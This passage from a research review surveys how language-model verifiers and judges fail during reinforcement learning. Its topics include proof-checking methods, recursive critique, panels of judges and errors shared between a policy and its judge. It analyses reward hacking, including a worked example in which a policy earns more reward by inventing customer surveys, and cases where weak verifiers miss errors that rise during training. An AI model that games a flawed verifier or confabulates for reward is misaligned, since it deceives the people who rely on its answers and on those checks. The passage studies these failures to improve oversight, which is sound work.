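Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter model to verify proofs and compared two rewards. Rewarding only the verdict raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 72.1%, and the model accepted slightly more valid proofs too. DeepSeek's report lacks this comparison, which favors rewarding the reasons as well. However, the test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two rewards is four or five proofs at most.

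### Proposing errors, then validating them

DeepSeek's verifier finds faults and scores the proof in one response, and the meta-verifier reviews the result. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for errors from the verdict. Its method, OSVerify, is for projects where AI produces more candidate results than experts can read and most candidates are wrong.

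1. A model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again, unless a part is already too small to divide. Counting the whole solution and the halves, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. A proposer looks for possible errors in each piece. It can still see the problem and the full solution, which prevents some of the misunderstandings that arise when a model reads a fragment alone.
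3. A validator considers each proposed error 16 times and calls it unreal, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any single error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

Suppose the proposer reports three errors in a proof, and they receive 1, 4 and 15 "substantial" votes out of 16. The proof's score is the highest share, 15/16 or 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. Votes for different errors aren't added together, so a proof with a dozen reported errors that receive 4 votes each scores only 0.25. The proposer can therefore suggest errors freely, as long as the validator is good at dismissing the false ones.

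Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, then measured the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected. All figures here are for gpt-oss-120b.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
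| Hard2Verify (olympiad problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research-level problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did. The reduction rose to 57% after the researchers trained the validator with GRPO on about 1,700 proposed errors, rewarding it for distinguishing substantial errors from the rest.

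The researchers chose the thresholds using the test solutions, which makes every method look better than it is. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows just one or two. In a fairer check, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 valid test solutions and 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting rejected none, because every threshold that kept the valid solutions also kept all the invalid ones. OSVerify's advantage therefore seems real, at least on Putnam problems.

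Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger commercial models on current research. They reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics, and found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions held up after revisions.

They then paired OSVerify with an AI system for solving mathematical problems. Together, the two systems proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, part of a large program of conjectures that connect number theory with other areas of mathematics. Experts confirmed the proofs. OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. The proof's authors and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake.

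These impressive finds are better evidence of what OSVerify can catch than of how often it is wrong. The researchers don't say how many false reports the experts had to read to confirm the real mistakes, and they didn't try to prove the Langlands statements without OSVerify.

### What a better filter saves

The value of such a filter depends on how rare good results are. Nie and colleagues calculate the number of expert reviews needed for each valid result that reaches an expert:

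reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Here *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* is the share of invalid candidates that the verifier filters out, and *f* is the share of valid candidates that it wrongly rejects. The 1 counts the review of the valid result, and the fraction counts the invalid candidates that experts read before reaching it.

Suppose 5% of candidates are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those. If it filters out 60% of the invalid candidates, then (0.95 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 8 invalid candidates pass for every valid one, so experts need 9 reviews per valid result. If it filters out 90%, only 2 invalid candidates pass for every valid one, and experts need 3 reviews.

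| Share of candidates that are valid | No filter | 60% of invalid ones filtered out | 90% filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 85 | 22 |

Voting would require about 14 reviews per valid result at the accuracy measured on research-level problems, again assuming that 5% of candidates are valid. OSVerify would require 9.4, or 8.5 with the trained validator. This saving is useful but much smaller than the Putnam results would suggest.

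The formula assumes that every review takes equally long and that experts never make mistakes. It also leaves out the harm of losing a discovery. With *f* at 5%, one valid result in 20 never reaches an expert, and losing it may matter more than several wasted reviews if valid results are very rare.

### Does the checker need a checker?

A meta-verifier is a language model and can make mistakes, so a developer might want another model to check it, and then another to check that one. The usual reply is that the task gets easier at each level, because a verifier has to search the whole proof to find a fault, while a meta-verifier only has to look at one place to judge a reported fault.

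Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge research-level solutions, either as a whole or one proposed error at a time. They used AUROC to measure how well its scores separated good items from bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual proposed errors. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people had labeled the solutions, whereas GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were substantial. Two language models may agree with each other more readily than either agrees with a person.

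*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested several levels of checking with people. College graduates answered multiple-choice exam questions, then critiqued pairs of other people's answers, and then critiqued pairs of those critiques. At each level they also chose their own answer. In mathematics, the accuracy of these answers rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, and then to 94% at a further level.

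Part of this gain comes from pooling more work, since each critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques. A majority vote among five answers, which takes about the same effort, reached 82%, so voting without critiques achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement from 66% to 91%.

Language models gained much less. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to a difficult question, Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct one 55.5% of the time. Further levels of critique didn't help, and accuracy at the third level was 52.3%. When both answers were wrong, the model recovered the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. Wen and colleagues used small, older models, and stronger ones may do better, but the results show that adding levels doesn't guarantee better judgments.

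A more reliable way to end the regress is to require evidence that something simpler can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is enough for a verifier with limited resources to evaluate the critique. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* is false, but it holds for every number from 0 to 39, so finding the error takes some searching. Once a critic names *n* = 40, anyone can confirm that the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41, without checking the critic's reasoning.

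Some faults have no such witness. DeepSeek's process relies instead on the experts who scored the first proofs and reviews. A single model then learned both verification and meta-verification, and in the last two rounds it labeled its own training data. This loop takes fewer resources than an endless series of checkers would, but the model's blind spots can pass from one round to the next.

### Faults that nobody reports

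Checking reported faults can't catch the faults that a verifier missed. If OSVerify's proposer finds the real error in 85% of invalid solutions, even a perfect validator can reject only those 85%. This seems to be why training the validator didn't help on Hard2Verify, where it already confirmed nearly every real error the proposer found.

A developer can also ask the checker to look for errors the verifier missed, as the prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) does. But the checker then has to search the proof itself, so its task is no longer easier than ordinary verification.

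A clean review is stronger evidence when the verifier catches more of the faults. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two small Qwen3 models look for errors in their own answers to olympiad questions. When the models reported an error, the answer was wrong 96% to 97% of the time, but they flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. These figures imply that just under half of all answers were wrong, and that 44% to 46% of those that passed were still wrong, so passing the check was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

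Jiacheng Xu and colleagues trained policies only to avoid rejected answers, without rewarding accepted ones. A policy trained this way learns little if rejections are rare, even when they are reliable. The method worked well on code and logic puzzles, where programs rejected the answers. On mathematics, where the models' own reviews were used instead, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts was 0.9 percentage points higher than with GRPO for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other.

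The errors that verifiers miss also tend to be hard to point to. Of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, 88% had reasoning errors or structural gaps, many of which show up only when a reader follows the whole argument. Human experts miss errors too. Nie and colleagues rechecked the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that the original graders had passed and found that 5 were invalid, and another expert confirmed this.

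### Rejections with no fault behind them

A rejection can also come from a technical failure. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open problem about sending messages over an unreliable channel. The system accepted a proof only if three models approved it. Twelve attempts reached this review, and the system rejected them all.

In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude verifier had returned an error or output the software couldn't read, which the software recorded as a rejection. Those attempts would have failed even if correct. The stored verdicts looked exactly like unanimous rejections, so the researchers found the problem only by tracing the individual calls. In training, failures like this would be false rejections. Benji Xu and colleagues suggest recording "no verdict" separately from "rejected", which would also stop an unchecked proof from passing.

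Correct fault reports caused a different problem. The system saved useful results in a library for later attempts, including some from the verifiers' reviews. In one review, a verifier found that a proof's equations gave 4/9, not the stated 5/8. The system stored this as a result, with no note that it corrected a failed argument. Of the 93 results added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. The researchers did not test whether these results misled later attempts, but 12% of the library's answers to the proof-writing models cited at least one of them.

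### Why proofs may be a favorable case

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a reported fault is unusually easy to check. The proof contains the disputed step and nearly everything needed to judge it, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as an error. One fatal error is also enough to reject a proof, so a verifier can stop once it has confirmed one. CriticGPT had similar advantages with code, but OpenAI still warned that its work covered only errors that a critic can point out in one place.

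A review of the market memo might say that it leaves out the cost of entry. A meta-verifier can settle that claim by looking for the figure in the memo. If the review says that the memo underestimates how rivals will respond, well-informed people may disagree about whether this is a fault.

Confirming the fault may not show whether the verdict was right, either. The OpenAI preprints contained real mistakes, but their main conclusions survived, and experts could show this by repairing the proofs. With a memo, somebody would have to judge whether the advice still holds without the faulty claim, which is close to the question the verifier had to answer. In experimental science, confirming a single reported fault may take a new experiment.

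## Errors that the policy and its verifier share

A verifier is unlikely to catch an error it would have made itself. Suppose the market memo says that foreign companies can get a license, and the policy and the verifier both learned this from the same outdated web pages. The verifier will pass the memo and may mark down one that gets the law right. Shared errors like this do more damage in training than verifier mistakes that are unrelated to what an answer says.

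### What random errors do to the reward

Let *q* be the chance that the policy's answer is right. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *r*, regardless of content. Right answers add q(1 − r) to the average reward and wrong ones add (1 − q)a, so the total is

a + q(1 − a − r)

The factor in brackets is J, the share of the training signal that remains after random errors. If *a* and *r* are both 10%, a policy that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34. Improving to 40% raises the reward to 0.42. This gain of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.10 a perfect verifier would give, but training still favors correct answers.

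Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do under GRPO. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

(1 − a − r) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, a policy with an imperfect verifier eventually becomes as accurate as one with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, it improved when *a* + *r* was below 1 and got worse when the sum was above 1. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model changes this result. As Gupta and Joshi point out, with that penalty the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on the errors, so longer training may not close the gap.

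The formula may also help explain why false acceptances tend to do more harm than false rejections on hard tasks. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time and the two error rates add up to 0.7. If all the errors are false rejections, few answers are rewarded, σ is 0.17, and the gap between right and wrong answers is 1.76. If they are all false acceptances, σ is 0.44 and the gap is only 0.68. In Rad and colleagues' runs with the same total, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a larger gap when the errors are false acceptances.

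A well-known gain from random rewards is poor evidence that training tolerates a bad verifier, because the model may already have seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on one test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but when the Qwen model was given the first 60% of each test problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

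### When one kind of wrong answer pays better

Now suppose the judge accepts 60% of memos that cite an invented customer survey, and still accepts only 10% of other wrong memos.

| What the policy does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers honestly and is right 30% of the time | 0.34 |
| Cites an invented survey | 0.60 |
| Answers honestly and is right 62.5% of the time | 0.60 |
| Answers honestly and is always right | 0.90 |

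A policy that is right 30% of the time can nearly double its reward by inventing surveys. Honesty would get a higher reward only if the policy were right more than 62.5% of the time. If the policy can tell which questions it knows, it gets the most reward by answering those honestly and confabulating on the rest. A test before training could miss this if the policy still rarely invented surveys.

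These figures describe an incentive, but training doesn't always follow it. To study when it does, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known faults to a perfect verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained policies to add and subtract decimals, and with the perfect verifier accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Fault added to the verifier | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Errors at random | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
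| Rejects every answer written in English | Slower learning; the Qwen policy switched to Chinese |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stopped improving early, because nearly every answer passed by step 50 |
| Accepts close answers only if they are too high, or only if they are too low | Worse than accepting both |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped at 64.3% |
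| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to 0.6% |

The verifier with the one-sided fault accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the one with the two-sided fault, so ranking the two by initial error rate put them in the wrong order.

The two words had such different effects because a policy that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while one rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the feature would get from a perfect verifier. Features that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage died out. If a policy mostly invents surveys when it has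 no real evidence, invented surveys probably have a negative conditional advantage, and whether they lead to collapse or die out would depend on how often the policy already invents them.

Even simple programs make errors that depend on content. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that check mathematical answers. One allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

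A policy does not necessarily learn to exploit such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined code tests that passed some faulty programs, and found that the share of false acceptances did not grow during training. Accuracy on separate tests stayed about the same, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Those bugs were concentrated in particular tasks, so an average over all tasks would hide them.

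### When both models give the same wrong answer

A judge without a reference answer often has to rely on its own answer. Suppose that answer is wrong, and 60% of the policy's wrong answers match it. The judge accepts those (*a* = 0.6) and rejects every right answer (*r* = 1), so 1 − *a* − *r* is −0.6 and training pushes the policy away from the truth. If this happens on one question in ten and the judge is perfect on the others, the average of 1 − *a* − *r* is still 0.84, so the judge looks good overall even though training reinforces its mistakes on a tenth of the questions.

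*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had made them.

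Kim and colleagues then used some of the models' answers as answer keys. These models overrated less accurate models because they accepted the errors they had in common. They also underrated more accurate models, since they couldn't reward a right answer to a question they got wrong themselves. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a policy to surpass its judge.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, because a question often has one tempting wrong option. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge's mistakes were to those of the model it was grading. Every judge favored models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen judge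 marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice versions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

In experiments that trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more when the two models' mistakes were less alike. A weaker model that makes different mistakes may therefore be worth using as a teacher even if it is no more accurate.

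Gupta and Joshi describe a direct test of how shared mistakes affect training, in which researchers replaced some or all of the correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the answers replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced. A method designed to correct for random verifier errors failed, even when the researchers supplied it with the true error rates.

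In the extreme case, a policy grades itself by majority vote, rewarding any answer that matches the most common one in its group. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards matched what an answer key would have given. When the majority is wrong, the other answers are usually wrong in different ways, so they correctly earn nothing. Training can therefore help for a while. In a longer run in another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising, probably because the policy's answers became more alike and more of its wrong answers matched the majority.

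### A formula for false agreement

Requiring two models to accept each claim should catch more errors than relying on one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how many false claims still get through. If the models accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

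p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They call this false agreement. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum at these rates) | 5% | 0% |

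Here, a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' errors lets through five times as many false claims as independent errors would. The second model still helps, since the better model alone would accept 5% of false claims.

Gorbett and colleagues measured real correlations by having 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same fixed claims. The claims came from five datasets that covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical entailment and film reviews. The researchers recorded each model's answers and also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

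When they adjusted the answers so that models accepted as many claims as the probes did, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the models' answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the first term of the formula, because the probes were more accurate. Unlike the models, the probes were trained on labeled examples, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are inherently a better source.

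### What contradictions can reveal without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, which developers don't know in open-ended tasks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish the minimum amount of false agreement without that knowledge. They present each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because each has accepted the false one.

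Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions show that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs, but the actual rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and without the answers, no one can tell this from a correct verdict.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone cannot establish a higher minimum, because they would be the same whichever claim in a pair were true. In their tests, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. On the three harder datasets in this part of the study, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' answers both accepted were false, but the contradictions alone could prove only that 2%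 to 11% were.

This check works worst on consistent models. If the policy and the judge both predict that a market will grow, they will accept the claim that it will grow and reject the claim that it won't. Training a judge to avoid contradicting itself could therefore bring the measured minimum close to zero without removing any shared errors. The check also needs real opposites, which are harder to write for strategy than for arithmetic. "The company should enter the market" and "the company should stay out" may both be wrong if it ought to wait a year.

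Developers often choose a judge from a different family of models to avoid shared errors. In this study, doing so lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. According to the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest reduction in correlation removes about one percentage point, and a less accurate judge can cancel that. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual combinations of models and dataset, so testing the particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

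### Models that check their own answers

In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, both models judged claims written by someone else. During training, however, a verifier judges a policy's answers, and sometimes the two are the same model. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then checked their answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

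To test whether the models were just lenient, the researchers also had each model check wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

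Two obvious remedies did little. When the researchers hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. When they replaced the image with a similar one to see whether the verdicts depended on it, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the right ones. Replacing the image changed some verdicts, but it barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

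Narrowing the test to one visual question helped more. When the proposed answer and a second attempt disagreed, the researchers turned the disagreement into a question such as which lung looks cloudier. The model answered it from the image without seeing either diagnosis, and its answer decided the verdict. This caught 24% of the false acceptances and wrongly overturned 12% of the correct ones. A full method based on this idea reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the answer. The method uses the same model throughout, so it can't help if the model misreads the image the same way each time.

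Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Across the five datasets, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end but accepted by the model, and 1.5% to 5.9% were right. The models were not trained in this experiment, but using the same verdicts as rewards would reinforce the errors they accepted.

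A verifier from another company can also miss many of a capable policy's errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check Qwen models' answers to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Larger models' errors are probably subtler, which makes them hard for any weak verifier to catch, whether or not it makes the same errors itself.

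The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o-mini rejected. Judging by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the error rate stayed at about 3%, but the true rate among the delivered answers rose from 14% to as high as 32%. This was a single training run, and the corrections made the model worse, but a developer who relied on the verifier to monitor training would not have noticed the increase in errors.

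### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take a vote. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how close to independent the errors of nine models from seven families are. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

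The effective number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more correlated and cut the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Choosing only the best judge from each family gave the same figure. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies.

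Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. In a separate test, where the judges chose between two answers, one of which was known to be better, it was worth 2.0. Kohli also estimated that groups of people provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many. That comparison favors people, because the same annotators' votes defined the right answers.

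More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, and on the main task none closed more than 1%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure with 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes did not show which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

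### Asking the same judge again

Repeating a check can remove a verifier's random errors, such as missing a flaw in a proof that it sometimes detects, but not errors it makes every time. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the cases in between. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and its chance of passing *k* checks is αᵏ. The answers that survive the early checks mostly have a high α, so each later check catches a smaller share of those that remain.

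The next table shows a case where half of all answers are right, the verifier never rejects a right one, and each check passes 30% of wrong answers on average. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same wrong answer.

| Checks passed | Answers that are right, if checks are independent | Answers that are right, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
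| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 3,000 times as many as a developer would expect from independent checks. If the verifier always accepts some errors, there is also a ceiling. When *p* is the share of answers that are right and *s* is the share of wrong answers that always pass, repeated checking can't raise the share of accepted answers that are right above

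p / (p + (1 − p)s)

With *p* at 50% and *s* at 10%, the ceiling is 91%. Han's work is theoretical and uses simulated data, so it shows how quickly correlation can spoil a calculation but not how correlated real checks are. A developer can estimate the correlation by running a verifier twice on each answer in a set known to be wrong. The answers have to come from the policy itself, because the verifier may catch other errors more easily.

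Repeated checks can even strengthen the incentive to confabulate. Suppose the judge from the earlier example must now accept a memo five times in a row, and its errors on honest memos are independent across checks. The result depends on what the 60% acceptance rate for invented surveys means.

| What the policy does | One check | Five checks, each survey passes 60% of the time | Five checks, 60% of surveys always pass |
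|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly and is right 30% of the time | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cites an invented survey | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the five checks are independent, they make honesty earn more reward. If the judge instead always accepts the plausible surveys and always rejects the others, inventing a survey now earns more than three times as much reward as an honest attempt, because the extra checks remove every error except the one the judge can't detect.

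### Errors shared within a group

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, and a verifier's errors average out within that group only to the extent that they are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to mathematics problems. The rule-based verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. By the formula that Kohli used, eight answers with that correlation average out errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones would.

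The correlation was much higher for answers containing square roots or intervals than for answers with stray spaces. But answers to the same prompt also share its difficulty, and Xin did not separate that effect from the verifier's trouble with particular kinds of answer. The result may also differ for a learned judge.

When a verifier makes the same error on every answer in a group, the harm is smaller than the correlation suggests. If it wrongly rejects all eight answers, the policy learns nothing from that group, whereas an error on one answer changes how that answer ranks against the rest. This may explain two results that Gupta and Joshi report from one study of code. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

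### Where independent information comes from

A change to the verifier helps against shared errors if it can bring in a fact that would contradict both models.

| Addition | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More checks by one judge | Votes | Errors that the judge always makes |
| More judges, or one from another family | Mostly votes | Errors common to most models |
| A proof checker or running code | Information | Whether the formal statement or test matches the task |
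| Retrieval | Information, if the models did not learn from the same faulty sources | Missing or copied evidence |
| An experiment or measurement | Information | Time, cost and what it measures |
| People who judge from their own evidence | Information | Time and expertise |

Information from outside the model can help even when it is unreliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates the policy's majority answer into Lean and rewards it only if Lean accepts a proof. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right, yet training with this reward worked about as well as training with the correct answers. For one model, the average score on nine tests was 35.4 with the Lean reward and 35.6 with the correct answers. In another study, a verifier that used tools was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Giving its verdicts extra weight in the policy's majority vote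 still improved on the plain vote for all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse. All this evidence comes from mathematics, where good tools exist.

A developer may not need outside information at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough when the fault would otherwise have stopped the policy's progress early, but they had to use it every second step when the fault would have caused a collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty verifier, but learned to combine it with right answers. In a majority-vote experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

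People add independent information only if they form their own view. OpenAI's trainers sometimes mislabeled answers after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented, and a person who reads a judge's approval before looking at a memo could be misled in the same way. It would be safer to have people record their own verdict before they see the judge's.

If people check only the cases on which models disagree, they will miss the errors that the models share, so they also need to check some claims that every model accepted. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to rank such claims by how likely they were to be false. Of the top tenth, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The classifier needed labeled examples to learn from and was much less accurate on datasets it hadn't seen. People can instead check a random sample, which requires no classifier. If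 5% of the accepted claims are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one false claim about 95% of the time, though whoever checks it still needs evidence that the models didn't supply.

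## Science and strategy: which parts can be tied to real outcomes

Real outcomes are evidence that neither the policy nor its judge produced. But they can confirm or refute only some parts of an answer, and they often arrive long after training has ended.

Suppose a model claims that a new additive makes a battery last 30% longer by keeping a film off one electrode. It also claims that researchers should study this additive before any rival. Another model writes the market memo. The table sorts some of their subclaims by when anyone could check them.

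| When a check is possible | Battery claim | Market memo |
|---|---|---|
| Now | A cited paper reports that the film shortens battery life; the 30% figure follows from the attached data | Foreign companies can get a license; the warehouse costs add up |
| Later | New cells with the additive outlast new cells without it | The market grows by 8% next year; the company breaks even within three years of entering |
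| Never directly | This additive deserves funding before its rivals | The company does better by entering than it would have by staying out; growth matters more than safe profits at home |

The explanation for the battery's longer life is harder to classify. An experiment can show that treated cells have a thinner film, but the additive might still extend the battery's life for some other reason.

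A laboratory, unlike the company, can also build 50 cells with the additive and 50 without, and see from the untreated cells what would have happened otherwise, at least on average.

### A ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and ranks the available checks by how sound they are and how hard they are for the system under test to game.

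| Tier | Check | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| I | A proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Running code or tests | Programming |
| III | A physical measurement or a simulation | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Whether a cited source supports a statement | Literature reviews |
| V | A learned reward model or another proxy | Research loops that rerun experiments without outside validation |
| VI | An expert's judgment | Projects shared between people and AI |
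| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | Language models as judges |

The memo's cost total can reach Tier II and its license claim Tier IV, but its advice reaches Tier VI at best. The survey describes a sharp drop in agreement with the truth once a program can no longer check the reward. It calls this drop a "reliability cliff", a term it credits to Narasimhan and Narasimhan. Mahmoud and colleagues compared weak and strong verifiers and showed that the size of the drop depends on the judge.

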